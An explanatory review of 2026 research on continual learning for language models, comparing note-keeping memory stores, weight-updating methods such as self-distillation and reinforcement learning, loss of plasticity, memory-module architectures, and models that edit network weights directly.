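For Mistral Large, the one-bit verdict raised success to 1.6 times the baseline and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without notes, compared with 5 with only verdicts. The averages understate the improvement because they include the first attempt, when the agent had no notes on the task. With corrections, Sonnet solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, about twice as many as it solved without notes.

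A rule written from a correction contains the verified solution to a task that the agent is about to see again, so the agent may have been copying out answers. The researchers correctly reply that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, and that a rule helps only if the agent recognises the situation it applies to, but the rule still supplies the solution. A real bank would get the same benefit only where customers keep making the same requests and somebody works out the right answer to each. Learning from verdicts alone, which gained about 4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), is a better test of learning from experience.

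The agent also often failed tasks after being told the answer. Mistral never solved 65 of the 97 tasks, and Sonnet never solved 35, although each received the verified solution after every failure. Either the model did not receive the right rule or it could not carry it out. After solving a task with the help of corrections, Mistral solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 61% without notes, though the tasks it solved with notes included harder ones.

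The rules also worked for a model that had not written them. The researchers froze each store and let the other model read it. Sonnet's rules helped Mistral more than its own rules had, even by its fourth attempt, when it solved 23 tasks. On tasks that the writer had solved but the reader had never solved without help, the reader succeeded about 31% of the time in both directions, although one of those figures rests on only seven tasks. This supports the assumption in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that a company can keep its notes when it changes models. But an earlier study that *Learning on the Job* cites found that notes can carry over the first model's habits and make the second perform worse than it would with no notes.

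All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. They ran each version once, in one field, and the feedback was always correct, whereas customers' feedback is often late, missing or wrong.

### Whether the lessons help with new tasks

The banking study did not test unseen types of task, but its schedule offers some evidence about whether lessons help with new tasks. Each model attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so late in the first round the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. These lessons made little difference to first attempts. Mistral solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without notes, and Sonnet solved 26 with corrections and 22 without notes. The researchers regard these results as no better than the baseline. They suggest that each task in this benchmark depends on its own rule, so there was little to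 carry over. They may be right, in which case the results apply to recurring work and not to whether an agent gets better at banking in general.

*Memento-Skills* directly tested the agent on new questions. Its notes, called skills, are folders of instructions and program code. When the agent gets a question wrong, the system identifies the skill most to blame and rewrites it, or writes a new one if the old one keeps failing. If a changed skill fails an automatically generated test, the system restores the previous version. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, stayed frozen.

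The agent practised on part of two question sets, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, and then answered the rest as a test. GAIA has practical questions that require web browsing and other tools, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions in eight academic subjects. The researchers compared the full system with one that retrieved skills and collected feedback in the same way but never improved the skills.

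| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | 100 | 788 |
| Test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Score without improving skills | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Score with improved skills | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| First-round score on the practice questions | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Skills at the end, from 5 at the start | 41 | 235 |

The gain on GAIA was about nine questions. During the test, the agent never used most of the skills it had improved during practice, because no test question was similar enough. Skills carried over better on Humanity's Last Exam, where a skill refined on one biology question was often useful for another.

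The practice scores are a reason for some caution about both gains. On GAIA, the full system did almost as well in its first round of practice as on the final test, and on Humanity's Last Exam the difference was about 8 points. If the practice and test questions were equally hard, the learning carried over from practice added much less to the test scores than the comparison with the weaker system implies. However, the first round is an imperfect baseline, because the agent could already learn from one question to the next during it.

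### Rules that reach the wrong task

A rule that is right for one kind of task can do harm when an agent applies it to another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured this with an agent that repairs faulty programs. The programs belonged to nine families, each needing its own kind of repair, such as handling boundary conditions or missing values. Over 12 rounds, a frozen model repaired programs and proposed short instructions for its own later use. The agent adopted an instruction only if it did better than the current one on a set of tests. The researchers then scored the agent from 0 to 1 on hidden tests covering all nine families.

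In each of the first eight runs, the agent adopted one instruction, about boundary conditions. The instruction raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.398, but the agent also applied it to every other task, which lowered the score by 0.461 on missing values and by 0.234 on rotation tasks. Averaged over the whole run, the agent scored 0.713, less than the 0.775 it would have scored by learning nothing. The agent's tests could not have revealed the problem, because the other task families had not come up yet. When the researchers supplied the same instruction only for boundary tasks and changed nothing else, the average rose to 0.816.

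They then ran 27 longer comparisons with the families in random order. An agent that kept a separate instruction for each family averaged 0.848, compared with 0.785 for one with a single shared instruction and 0.793 for one that never updated its notes. In another test, they deliberately gave the agent the wrong family's instruction. It scored 0.686, well below the 0.764 it scored with its original general instruction. With the right family's instruction, it scored 0.862.

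The score of 0.848 depended on labels identifying each task's family, which office requests do not have. When a trained program had to identify the family instead, the average score fell to 0.810, not far above that of the agent that learned nothing, and 14 of the 46 instructions that the learning agent adopted lowered its score on some other family.

Strict testing lowered the agent's scores. With a looser test, the agent adopted 287 instructions instead of 63 and averaged 0.036 higher. On a final set of tasks, it scored 0.953 instead of 0.862. Eleven of the 287 instructions lowered its next score, whereas none of the 63 did. A developer who insists that no new note make anything worse can therefore lose substantial average performance, even with fixed weights.

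The benefit also depended on how much the model had already learned. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model for these tasks, the agent averaged 0.914 with separate instructions and 0.909 with none, a difference too small to be meaningful. In the bank experiment, by contrast, the stronger of the two models gained more percentage points from notes. This is probably because a stronger model has already learned to repair ordinary programs but could not have learned a particular bank's rules.

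### What happens as the store grows

New training can damage a model's old abilities, whereas adding notes does not overwrite old notes. But an agent can still lose the use of a note if newer ones rank above it in searches, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, calls functional forgetting.

Suppose a search returns the five best matches, and 1% of the other notes match a request better than the right one does. With 100 notes in the store, about one outranks the right note, so the agent still sees the right note. With 1,000 notes, about ten outrank it, and it never reaches the context window. The right note is still in the store, so checking that the agent has kept all its notes would not reveal the problem.

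*Memento-Skills* argues theoretically that a larger library should help because it is more likely to contain something close to the current task. A search is then more likely to find something useful, and the model has less to work out for itself. The survey warns that larger stores also collect duplicate, outdated and contradictory notes, which make searches worse. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how well somebody maintains the store. A library of 235 skills is too small to show which would be larger for an agent that works for years.

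Better search helps up to a point. In a test of the Memento system, matching by keywords found a suitable skill for 29% of tasks, and the agent solved 50% of them. A general-purpose search by meaning raised those figures to 53% and 79%. A search model trained specifically to predict which skill would work found a suitable one for 58% of tasks, but the agent solved only 80%. Evidently, a capable model can often solve a task without the ideal note.

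Summarising keeps a store small but loses information. According to *Learning on the Job*, Zahn and Chana (2026) found that compressing an agent's accumulated context lost 60% of the facts in it and silently dropped some of the limits on the agent's behaviour. Patel had the same problem when Claude Code's summary left out the reason for an optimisation. The bank agent avoided it by storing each rule separately, but this left more rules to search.

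### Learning ideas that the weights lack

Banking rules and program repairs, like new library functions, are weak evidence about Byrnes's linear algebra thought experiment. Some 2026 benchmarks come closer.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models of late 2025 on material that their training could not have covered. Experts wrote 500 sets of this material, including the legal system of an invented country, new programming languages and experimental data with a law to discover. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks, while the average was 17.2%. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1%, so the successes show learning from the context window.

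The low scores are harder to interpret. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer must meet all of them. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Many of the failures were fairly mundane. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke formatting instructions, and 55% ignored something in the material. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the criteria it examined back to the task or the material, usually to an explicit statement. Twelve methods meant to help models use the material did little better than giving them all of it. Overlooking a stated requirement makes a model unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model can't grasp a new idea.

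The tasks closest to Byrnes's case require a model to infer laws from data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. On these tasks, the average fell to 11.8%. Byrnes expects extra reasoning to help little in such cases. Across all tasks, more reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, which fits his view. But it helped more on experimental data, adding 5.9 points, even though this is one of the areas where he would expect it to help least. The results are about a year old, so they are a poor guide to current models.

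*CLBench-V* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes images, distinguishes between finding relevant evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. This should make it easier to tell carelessness from a failure to understand.

The experiment closest to Byrnes's uses a model trained on almost nothing written after 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a network with 13 billion weights on old books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions, and another of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computing. They then gave models of both kinds, in several sizes, a few Python functions and had them write new ones. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's 100 tries worked.

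The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For the best of these answers, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and had to write one that decodes it. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. It could have learned that idea from its old books, so it needed only the notation from the context.

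This fits Byrnes's prediction, but the explanation may simply be that the model was weak. Even its modern relatives solved at most about a quarter of the problems. Much of the model's training text came from poor scans, and in a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. The test was also much harsher than the one Byrnes imagines, because the model had a few examples instead of textbooks and could not run its programs to see what went wrong. An intelligent person from 1930 might not have done much better under those conditions.

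The old models' lack of modern knowledge also shows in how well they predict text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared several such models on text from before and after their cutoffs. They needed between 19% and 42% more information to encode the later text. Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, needed 42% more for text from after its cutoff. These figures measure how unfamiliar the later world is to a frozen model, but the models were given nothing to read about it beforehand, so the figures are little evidence of what notes could teach them.

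Some facts from after 1930 also leaked into talkie's training data, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would make any success at Python less impressive, but they can't explain the failures.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues planned to train a GPT-3-level model and estimated that enough old text exists to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT. A model that capable could read a Python textbook, run its own programs and keep notes on its mistakes for weeks, which would test Byrnes's claim much more directly than a few examples can.

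## Experiments in which the weights keep changing

The note-taking experiments can't show whether notes work as well as updating the weights, because none of them gave the same experience to a model that could change its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the Berkeley study from July 2026, made that comparison. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on a series of tasks using eight methods, some of which rewrote its prompt while others retrained it. They concluded that prompts alone are not enough in most settings.

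The Berkeley study uses "continual learning" in the broad sense. The other experiments in this section are about weight updating.

### Scoring what a model keeps and carries forward

The researchers tested the model on every task after every stage of learning. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after stage i, where stage 0 is the untouched model and K is the last stage. Two averages summarise the results:

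backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over every task k except the last

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over every task k except the first

Backward transfer is the standard forgetting score under another name. Suppose a model learns tasks A, B and C in turn. Its score on A is 70% just after learning A and 55% at the end, and its score on B falls from 65% to 60%. Backward transfer is then

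((55 − 70) + (60 − 65)) ÷ 2 = −10

Task C doesn't count, because the model learned nothing after it.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier learning helps with tasks the model has not trained on yet. For example, a model that will learn tasks A, B and C in order might score 40% on B and 50% on C before learning any of them. If it then scores 44% on B after learning A, and 48% on C after learning A and B, forward transfer is the average change, (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = +1 percentage point.

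A model that never learns anything scores zero on both measures, so a backward transfer near zero is impressive only if accuracy has also gone up.

### Eight ways to change one model

| Method | What it changes | What carries over to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt, by proposing rewrites and keeping those that score best | The latest prompt |
| ACE | A playbook of short written tips that goes in front of each task | The playbook |
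| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | All the weights, by imitating given answers | The new weights |
| SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) | All the weights, by matching a teacher model, here the model from the previous stage | The new weights, which become the next teacher |
| GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) | All the weights, by making the better of several attempts more likely | The new weights |
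| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring the model's higher-scoring answers over its lower-scoring ones | The new weights |
| Cartridges | A block of trained numbers that the frozen model reads as if it were earlier text | Nothing, since each stage builds a new block from all the material so far |
| In-place TTT (test-time training) | Some weights in a few layers, while the model reads | The results of some slower training, but not the changes made while reading |

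The training setup differed between methods. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO each took about 16 training steps per stage over 500 examples. In-place TTT took 50 steps, and Cartridges trained on 8,192 practice conversations that the model had generated. At the learning rate that SDFT used on the unrelated tasks, SFT ruined the model within about one stage, so the researchers cut SFT's learning rate tenfold. This may explain some of its weak results.

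### Three unrelated tasks

The model learned to call software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE's scores were a little steadier but followed the same pattern. Only SDFT ended with all three scores at or above those of the original model. With Cartridges and In-place TTT, scores mostly stayed level or fell.

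Some of the apparent forgetting here may be formatting errors. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt tuned for biology could therefore make the model fail financial questions by giving correct answers in the wrong format.

The study also used one prompt for all three tasks. A developer could instead save the financial prompt and reload it for financial questions, as with the program-repair agent's separate instructions, if the system could tell which questions were financial. Separate adapters could protect the weight-updating methods in the same way.

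### Changed facts

For the next setting, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026, all after the model's training cutoff. At each of three stages, most methods received 500 facts that had changed, while Cartridges and In-place TTT received the articles. The tests covered 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same.

GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 out of 1 at the first stage and 0.24 at the last, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untouched model without a similar drop on unchanged facts. The researchers use the term "catastrophic memorizing" for the failure to replace an outdated belief without disturbing others.

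Most of the damage disappeared after the data was cleaned. Many of the supposed changes were only reformatted names or reordered lists, and the original scoring treated partly correct answers as either right or wrong. On the cleaned version, scores on unchanged facts barely changed, but most methods also learned almost nothing about the changed facts. On the last set, GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untouched model, a difference of two or three answers on a 50-question test.

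A more basic problem may be that the training did not contain the answers to the test. The study lists the 50 changed facts in each test separately from the 500 in training, and if the two sets did not overlap, learning the name of one town's new mayor would not have helped a model name another town's. GEPA may have had an advantage, because the scores that guided its rewriting came from a validation set that included changed facts.

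None of the eight methods could look up a document. Retrieving the current article is the obvious way for a frozen model to deal with a changed fact, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a model's weights must be updated when facts change.

### Company filings

In the third setting, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The methods trained the model on filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time.

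SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, and Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. The two prompt methods and GRPO got worse at predicting later years, and SFT stayed close to chance. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice on financial analysis, but its prompt did not include a simpler rule that the researchers found. Reading only certain sections of the report would have made money before the pandemic.

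The 62% figure is less impressive than it looks. The study held back 50 filings per year for testing, and by the end of the sequence 2020 was the only future year left, so 62% means about 31 correct predictions. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 6% of the time. With eight methods and several years, one result that good is not surprising. A model could also score well by favouring one answer in a year when most shares moved in the same direction.

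GRPO's failure is easier to explain. It reinforces attempts that earn a reward, and when share prices are mostly noise, many of those attempts are right by luck.

### Chains of web actions

The last setting is the closest to how people use agents. An agent worked in Gmail on chains of steps that depended on one another, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a particular email. A program checked the state of the app after each step, and a chain counted as a success only if every step worked.

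An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. If all steps are equally hard and independent, the success rate per step rose from about 69% to 77%. At that higher rate, an agent would complete only about 8% of ten-step chains, which helps explain why every system in the study did badly on the longest ones.

The weight-updating method used Qwen3-8B, which could not complete any chain longer than one step before training. After fine-tuning, it completed 60.0% of one-step chains, 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. GPT-OSS-120B, a frozen model about 15 times larger, completed 60%, 40%, 17% and 0% of chains of those lengths without learning anything.

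These results do not show which method is better, because the two ran on models of different sizes and learned from different things. ACE drew its tips from the agent's own attempts, whereas the small model imitated successful runs by larger models, which is closer to ordinary training than to learning on the job. The researchers held back no chains for testing the playbook, so some of its tips may have come from the same chains they scored it on.

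### Whether prompts fall short

The conclusion about prompts is stronger than these results support. Prompts helped on the web chains at every length. On the changed facts, GEPA scored highest on the main test, though it may have had an unfair advantage, and the study left out retrieval. On the filings, no method clearly beat chance. The remaining evidence comes from the unrelated tasks, where the prompt methods lost their gains, but one prompt was required to handle every task.

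The researchers acknowledge that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. This matters because notes and prompts depend on how well the model can use what it reads.

An optimiser that keeps rewriting a single prompt to suit the latest task will probably damage the model's performance on earlier ones. SDFT did well at keeping several skills in one set of weights, but the test sets had 50 to 128 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

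### Learning from a better-informed copy

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared updating a model's weights with giving a frozen model the right document. They asked a model with 7 billion weights questions about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which it had not been trained on.

| What the model had | All details correct (%) | Correct information and no errors (%) | Indirect questions correct (%) |
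|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen weights and the right article | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |

The frozen model did slightly better, but only because the researchers always gave it the right article. It got nothing right without the article, so if it had relied on a search that found the article less than about 98% of the time, it would have scored below self-distillation on the strictest measure (0.98 × 91 ≈ 89). A search should be able to find the article that often when a question names a particular earthquake, but this is harder when the question is indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

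The self-distillation method is SDFT in its original form, and it works as follows.

1. The model answers a question on its own. In this role it is the student.
2. A copy of the model sees the same question together with an expert's answer. This copy is the teacher.
3. For each token that the student wrote, the training program checks how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point.
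4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

One way to understand the training is as a reward for each token:

reward = log p(token | question, expert's answer) − log p(token | question)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A token that the expert's answer makes less likely gets a negative reward. Nobody has to design a separate scoring system, because the score comes from the model's own in-context learning.

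The student trains on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to copy an expert's wording, which can be far from what it would normally write. In one test on software tools, the SFT model's output differed from the original model's almost twice as much as the teacher's did (1.26 compared with 0.68, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions). Smaller changes in a model's output tend to cause less forgetting.

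Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, and self-distillation kept each skill while adding the next. With SFT, performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on. They also trained a reasoning model on medical questions using answers that included no reasoning. SFT shortened the model's answers and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

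Self-distillation depends on a capable model. With 3 billion weights, the teacher was too weak and SFT did better. Self-distillation beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student also learned some of the teacher's response patterns, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text.

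For the three skills, Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation only with other training methods. A frozen model that could look up similar solved examples might also have done well. So the results are good evidence that weight updating has improved, but weaker evidence that developers need it.

The Berkeley version of SDFT used a teacher from the previous stage, which pulled the model back towards its old answers. This may be why it preserved skills well but learned so few changed facts.

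### When self-distillation breaks down

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related method as a model learned a longer sequence of subjects: mathematics, science, software tools and then programming. The method was SDPO in its original form, where the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. (The Berkeley study used the same name for a method that compares pairs of answers.)

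Training with SDPO quickly raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to only 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, however, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its score on software tools was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. When the teacher copied the student's changes more quickly, the model's scores collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

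The likely reason is that SDPO gives the model more to learn than GRPO does. GRPO only scores the whole answer, so any correct answer will do and the model can change as little as necessary. SDPO gives the model a target for every token, and these targets reflect the teacher's formatting habits and mistakes. Because the teacher follows the student, it picks up these habits and mistakes again and passes them on more strongly.

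Wang and colleagues found that SDPO hurt performance most on tasks moderately similar to the training task. Performance improved on very similar tasks, and on very different ones it mostly stayed the same or improved. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell after every kind of SDPO training they tried, including training on science. A developer who tested only the new skill and a few distant ones could easily miss these losses.

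Two simple changes helped. Holding the teacher fixed for ten steps and then refreshing it raised the mathematics score of the faster-changing version from 34.4% to 55.0%. After training on mathematics alone, the researchers also undid half of the change to the weights and kept only its strongest components. This raised the score on logic puzzles from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, but lowered the mathematics score from 56.4% to 50.2%. They did not show that either change would prevent a collapse over a long sequence of tasks.

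These experiments tested SDPO rather than SDFT, so they do not overturn Shenfeld and colleagues' results. But they show that training a model on its own answers is not enough to prevent forgetting. GRPO's success must also be weighed against its failure on the company filings. It seems to work well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and poorly when the reward depends mostly on luck. Much of what a deployed assistant experiences falls between these two cases.

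### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for a very long time can also become worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in image recognition and reinforcement learning, with many variations of the network and training method. Richard Sutton was one of the researchers, and the result supports his view that today's training methods are unsuited to lifelong learning.

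The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a small fraction of its least-used units to random values. In a layer of 1,000 units, for example, a rate of one reset per 10,000 units per step would replace one unit about every ten steps. Only methods that kept adding variety to the network in this way preserved its ability to learn indefinitely.

In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2026) followed up by comparing resetting whole units with resetting individual weights. They found that resetting weights worked better in networks with few units and in networks with layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a layer on a similar scale. Otherwise the two methods did equally well. Transformers normally include some form of normalisation, so resetting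 weights may suit them better, although the result may not carry over from smaller networks.

In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks lose the ability to learn. Training reduces error by following the slope of the error surface downhill. They found that before a network fails on a new task, the surface around its weights has lost most of its useful curvature, which leaves training little slope to follow.

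The language model experiments described above are too short to reveal this problem. They cover three to six stages, and the main Berkeley methods took fewer than 100 training steps in total. A model that updated itself every day would go through 365 stages in a year. Developers who retrain in batches can avoid the problem by going back to an earlier copy and training it on everything collected since, though each retraining takes more computation than the last.

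### Models that change while they read

Some designs build weight updating into the model, so that part of it changes during use without a separate training run. The memory module in Google's Titans is itself a small neural network. It converts each piece of text into a key k and a value v, and learns to produce v when given k. Its weights M change as follows:

S(t) = η S(t − 1) − θ ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

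M(t) = (1 − α) M(t − 1) + S(t)

The gradient term is large when the text is surprising, meaning that the module predicted v badly. S carries some of that surprise over to later text, η controls how much, and θ controls the size of each update. α makes old memories fade. The model learns how to set η, θ and α during its original training, so in effect it learns what to remember.

The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million weights. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered more than 90% of questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens of text. This is a good result for such a small model, but the test measures memory over one long input rather than improvement over months of work.

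Hope, a later design from the same researchers, has several blocks that update at different speeds. The fast blocks adapt to the current text, and the slow ones retain more lasting information. In one experiment, the researchers rebuilt part of a Llama 3 model this way and trained the model on another 15 billion tokens. They then had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in its context. An ordinary model lost most of its Manchu after learning Kalamang. With three update speeds, the rebuilt model did almost as well as when it learned only one language. This is closer to continual learning, though the experiment tested only two languages in sequence.

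In-place TTT also changes weights as it reads, but it resets them for the next input. It was therefore unlikely to accumulate much from one input to the next in the Berkeley comparison, so the researchers included it partly as a reference point.

Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network in advance to read a document and produce a LoRA adapter for it in a single pass. With the adapter attached, the main model can answer questions about the document without retraining or having the document in its context window.

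### What separate weights for each user would cost

Providers can serve a shared model cheaply because they process requests from many users together. The chip reads the weights from memory once to produce the next token for all of them. If every user has different weights, the chip has to read each user's set.

One copy of a model with 8 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes 16 GB. The table shows how much data the system would have to hold in memory and read for each token to serve 64 users at once. It assumes that an adapter is 0.4% of the model's size and a Titans-style memory module is 5%.

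| What each user has | Weights for 64 users |
|---|---|
| Nothing separate | 16 GB |
| An adapter | 20 GB |
| A memory module and the running record of surprise that it needs | 118 GB |
| A full copy of the model | 1,024 GB |

A cheap consumer product can't support separate full copies of the model, though a large company might pay for its own. Adapters add only about a quarter. A memory module is expensive mainly because its running record of surprise is as large as the module. It also has to calculate gradients and write new weights during use, which an ordinary model doesn't.

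This overstates the disadvantage of separate weights, because long contexts also take up memory for each user. Qwen3-8B keeps about 0.15 MB of intermediate results for every token in its window, so 100,000 tokens of notes and conversation take up about 15 GB per user. A memory module of fixed size could save space by replacing some of that. Whether it would save money depends on how much of the context it could replace without making the answers worse.

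### Models that edit weights directly

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could improve another model by editing that model's weights without any training, a technique they call weight-space programming. The models it edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

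In the best-known example, Astra worked on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra could run Python code, inspect the weights and study the model's answers to practice problems. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

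Astra did this mostly by repairing a fault. In 93% of its answers, the small model repeated itself until it ran out of space. According to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra traced the repetition to two layers and reduced the share of unfinished answers to 33.1%. The model's score for following instructions also rose from 21% to 62.3%. When the MIT researchers tried the same technique on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself, they found no significant improvement in mathematics. That model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one faulty part that Astra could adjust.

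This kind of repair shows that changing a very small share of the weights can greatly affect tasks the editor was not working on. It is not an argument for continual learning, because a developer could make the repair once and then freeze the model again.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested whether such edits can teach a model something new. They gave four leading models 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and had them edit a model with half a billion weights so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt.

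| Method | Average accuracy over six tasks |
|---|---|
| Frozen model without examples | 0.3% |
| Frozen model with 16 examples in its prompt | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 86.5% |
| LoRA | 87.9% |
| Editing by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% |

Astra's lead is smaller than it appears because it had prior knowledge of the tasks and could generate more examples. When limited to the 16 examples provided, its average fell to 81.0%, while the fine-tuning methods scored between 86.5% and 88.2%.

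The gap was wider when Skianis and Likas changed the wording of the prompt. The frozen model with examples still scored 89%, while a model fine-tuned through a small change to one matrix fell to 48% and one edited by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%. The edits had tied the new skill to the exact format of the prompt. When the editors knew that the test would use four wordings, the edited models averaged 78% across them, against 88% for the frozen model. For small tasks like these, putting examples in the context window was as accurate as changing the weights and much more reliable.

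Edits can also interfere with other abilities. After Gemini 4 edited models in longer sessions, the models lost an average of 13 points on the other tasks. Two of the edits that caused these losses changed fewer than 5,000 weights.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) are more sceptical in *WeightBench*. They tested leading agents on 42 tasks and concluded that the agents could read small networks and write simple control programs as weights, but could not yet repair language models. The MIT result may be an exception because a single fault caused most of the failures.

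Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model with 27 billion weights edit itself without a stronger editor. The model had access to its weights and its graded answers to practice problems. It could run code and test its edits, but it could not use ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Part of the improvement again came from fewer answers running out of space; before the edit, one answer had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

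Smaller models from the same family could not do this. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. If the ability keeps improving with size, larger models may be able to make much more useful changes.

Fan and colleagues report that accuracy only rose over eight sessions, but in five of them the model chose not to submit an edit. Each session also began from the original weights, so a successful edit replaced the previous one, and the model never had to add a new change while keeping an earlier one.

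## Experiments on frozen components inside larger systems

The experiments described so far either kept all of a model's weights fixed or let training change them. A developer can also freeze one trained part of a system and train the rest around it. Experiments on this usually train the system once for a new task and measure how freezing the part affects performance. One round of training doesn't test continual learning in either sense. In one experiment, freezing the part lowered the score by 20 points out of 100, but in others the system with the frozen part did better.

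### Three ways to reuse a backbone

Suppose that a factory wants software that marks scratches on steel. Its engineers start from a backbone that has learned from millions of ordinary photographs. The backbone g turns a photograph x into a long list of numbers, called features. A smaller network h, called the head, turns the features into an answer:

answer = h(g(x))

The engineers can freeze g and train only h, add an adapter inside g and train it with h while keeping g's original weights frozen, or fine-tune everything. The drop in score from freezing is the score after full fine-tuning minus the score with the frozen backbone, provided both systems start from the same backbone and learn from the same data. A negative drop means freezing helped.

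If the backbone produces the same features for a scratched plate and a clean one, training only the head cannot make the model distinguish them. An adapter can solve this because it changes the features. Full fine-tuning can change them more, but with a greater risk of damaging useful ones.

### Everyday photographs

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared all three options using the 86-million-weight version of DINOv2, a widely used backbone from Meta. The tasks were detection (drawing a box around each object and naming it), segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category such as road or sky), and estimating how far away each part of an indoor scene is.

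| What the researchers trained | Weights trained in the backbone | Detection score | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head only | 0 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 0.292 |
| The head and LoRA | 2.4 million | 52.2 | 52.5 | 0.284 |
| The head and the SIGMA adapter | 1.5 million | 54.4 | 56.4 | 0.259 |
| Everything | 85.7 million | 55.7 | 57.1 | 0.245 |

Freezing the backbone lowered detection and segmentation scores by about 5 points each. Xiong and colleagues' SIGMA adapter recovered about three quarters of the loss in detection and seven eighths in segmentation. The results were similar with two other backbones. Freezing either one lowered detection scores by a little over 4 points, and the adapter reduced the loss to about 1 point.

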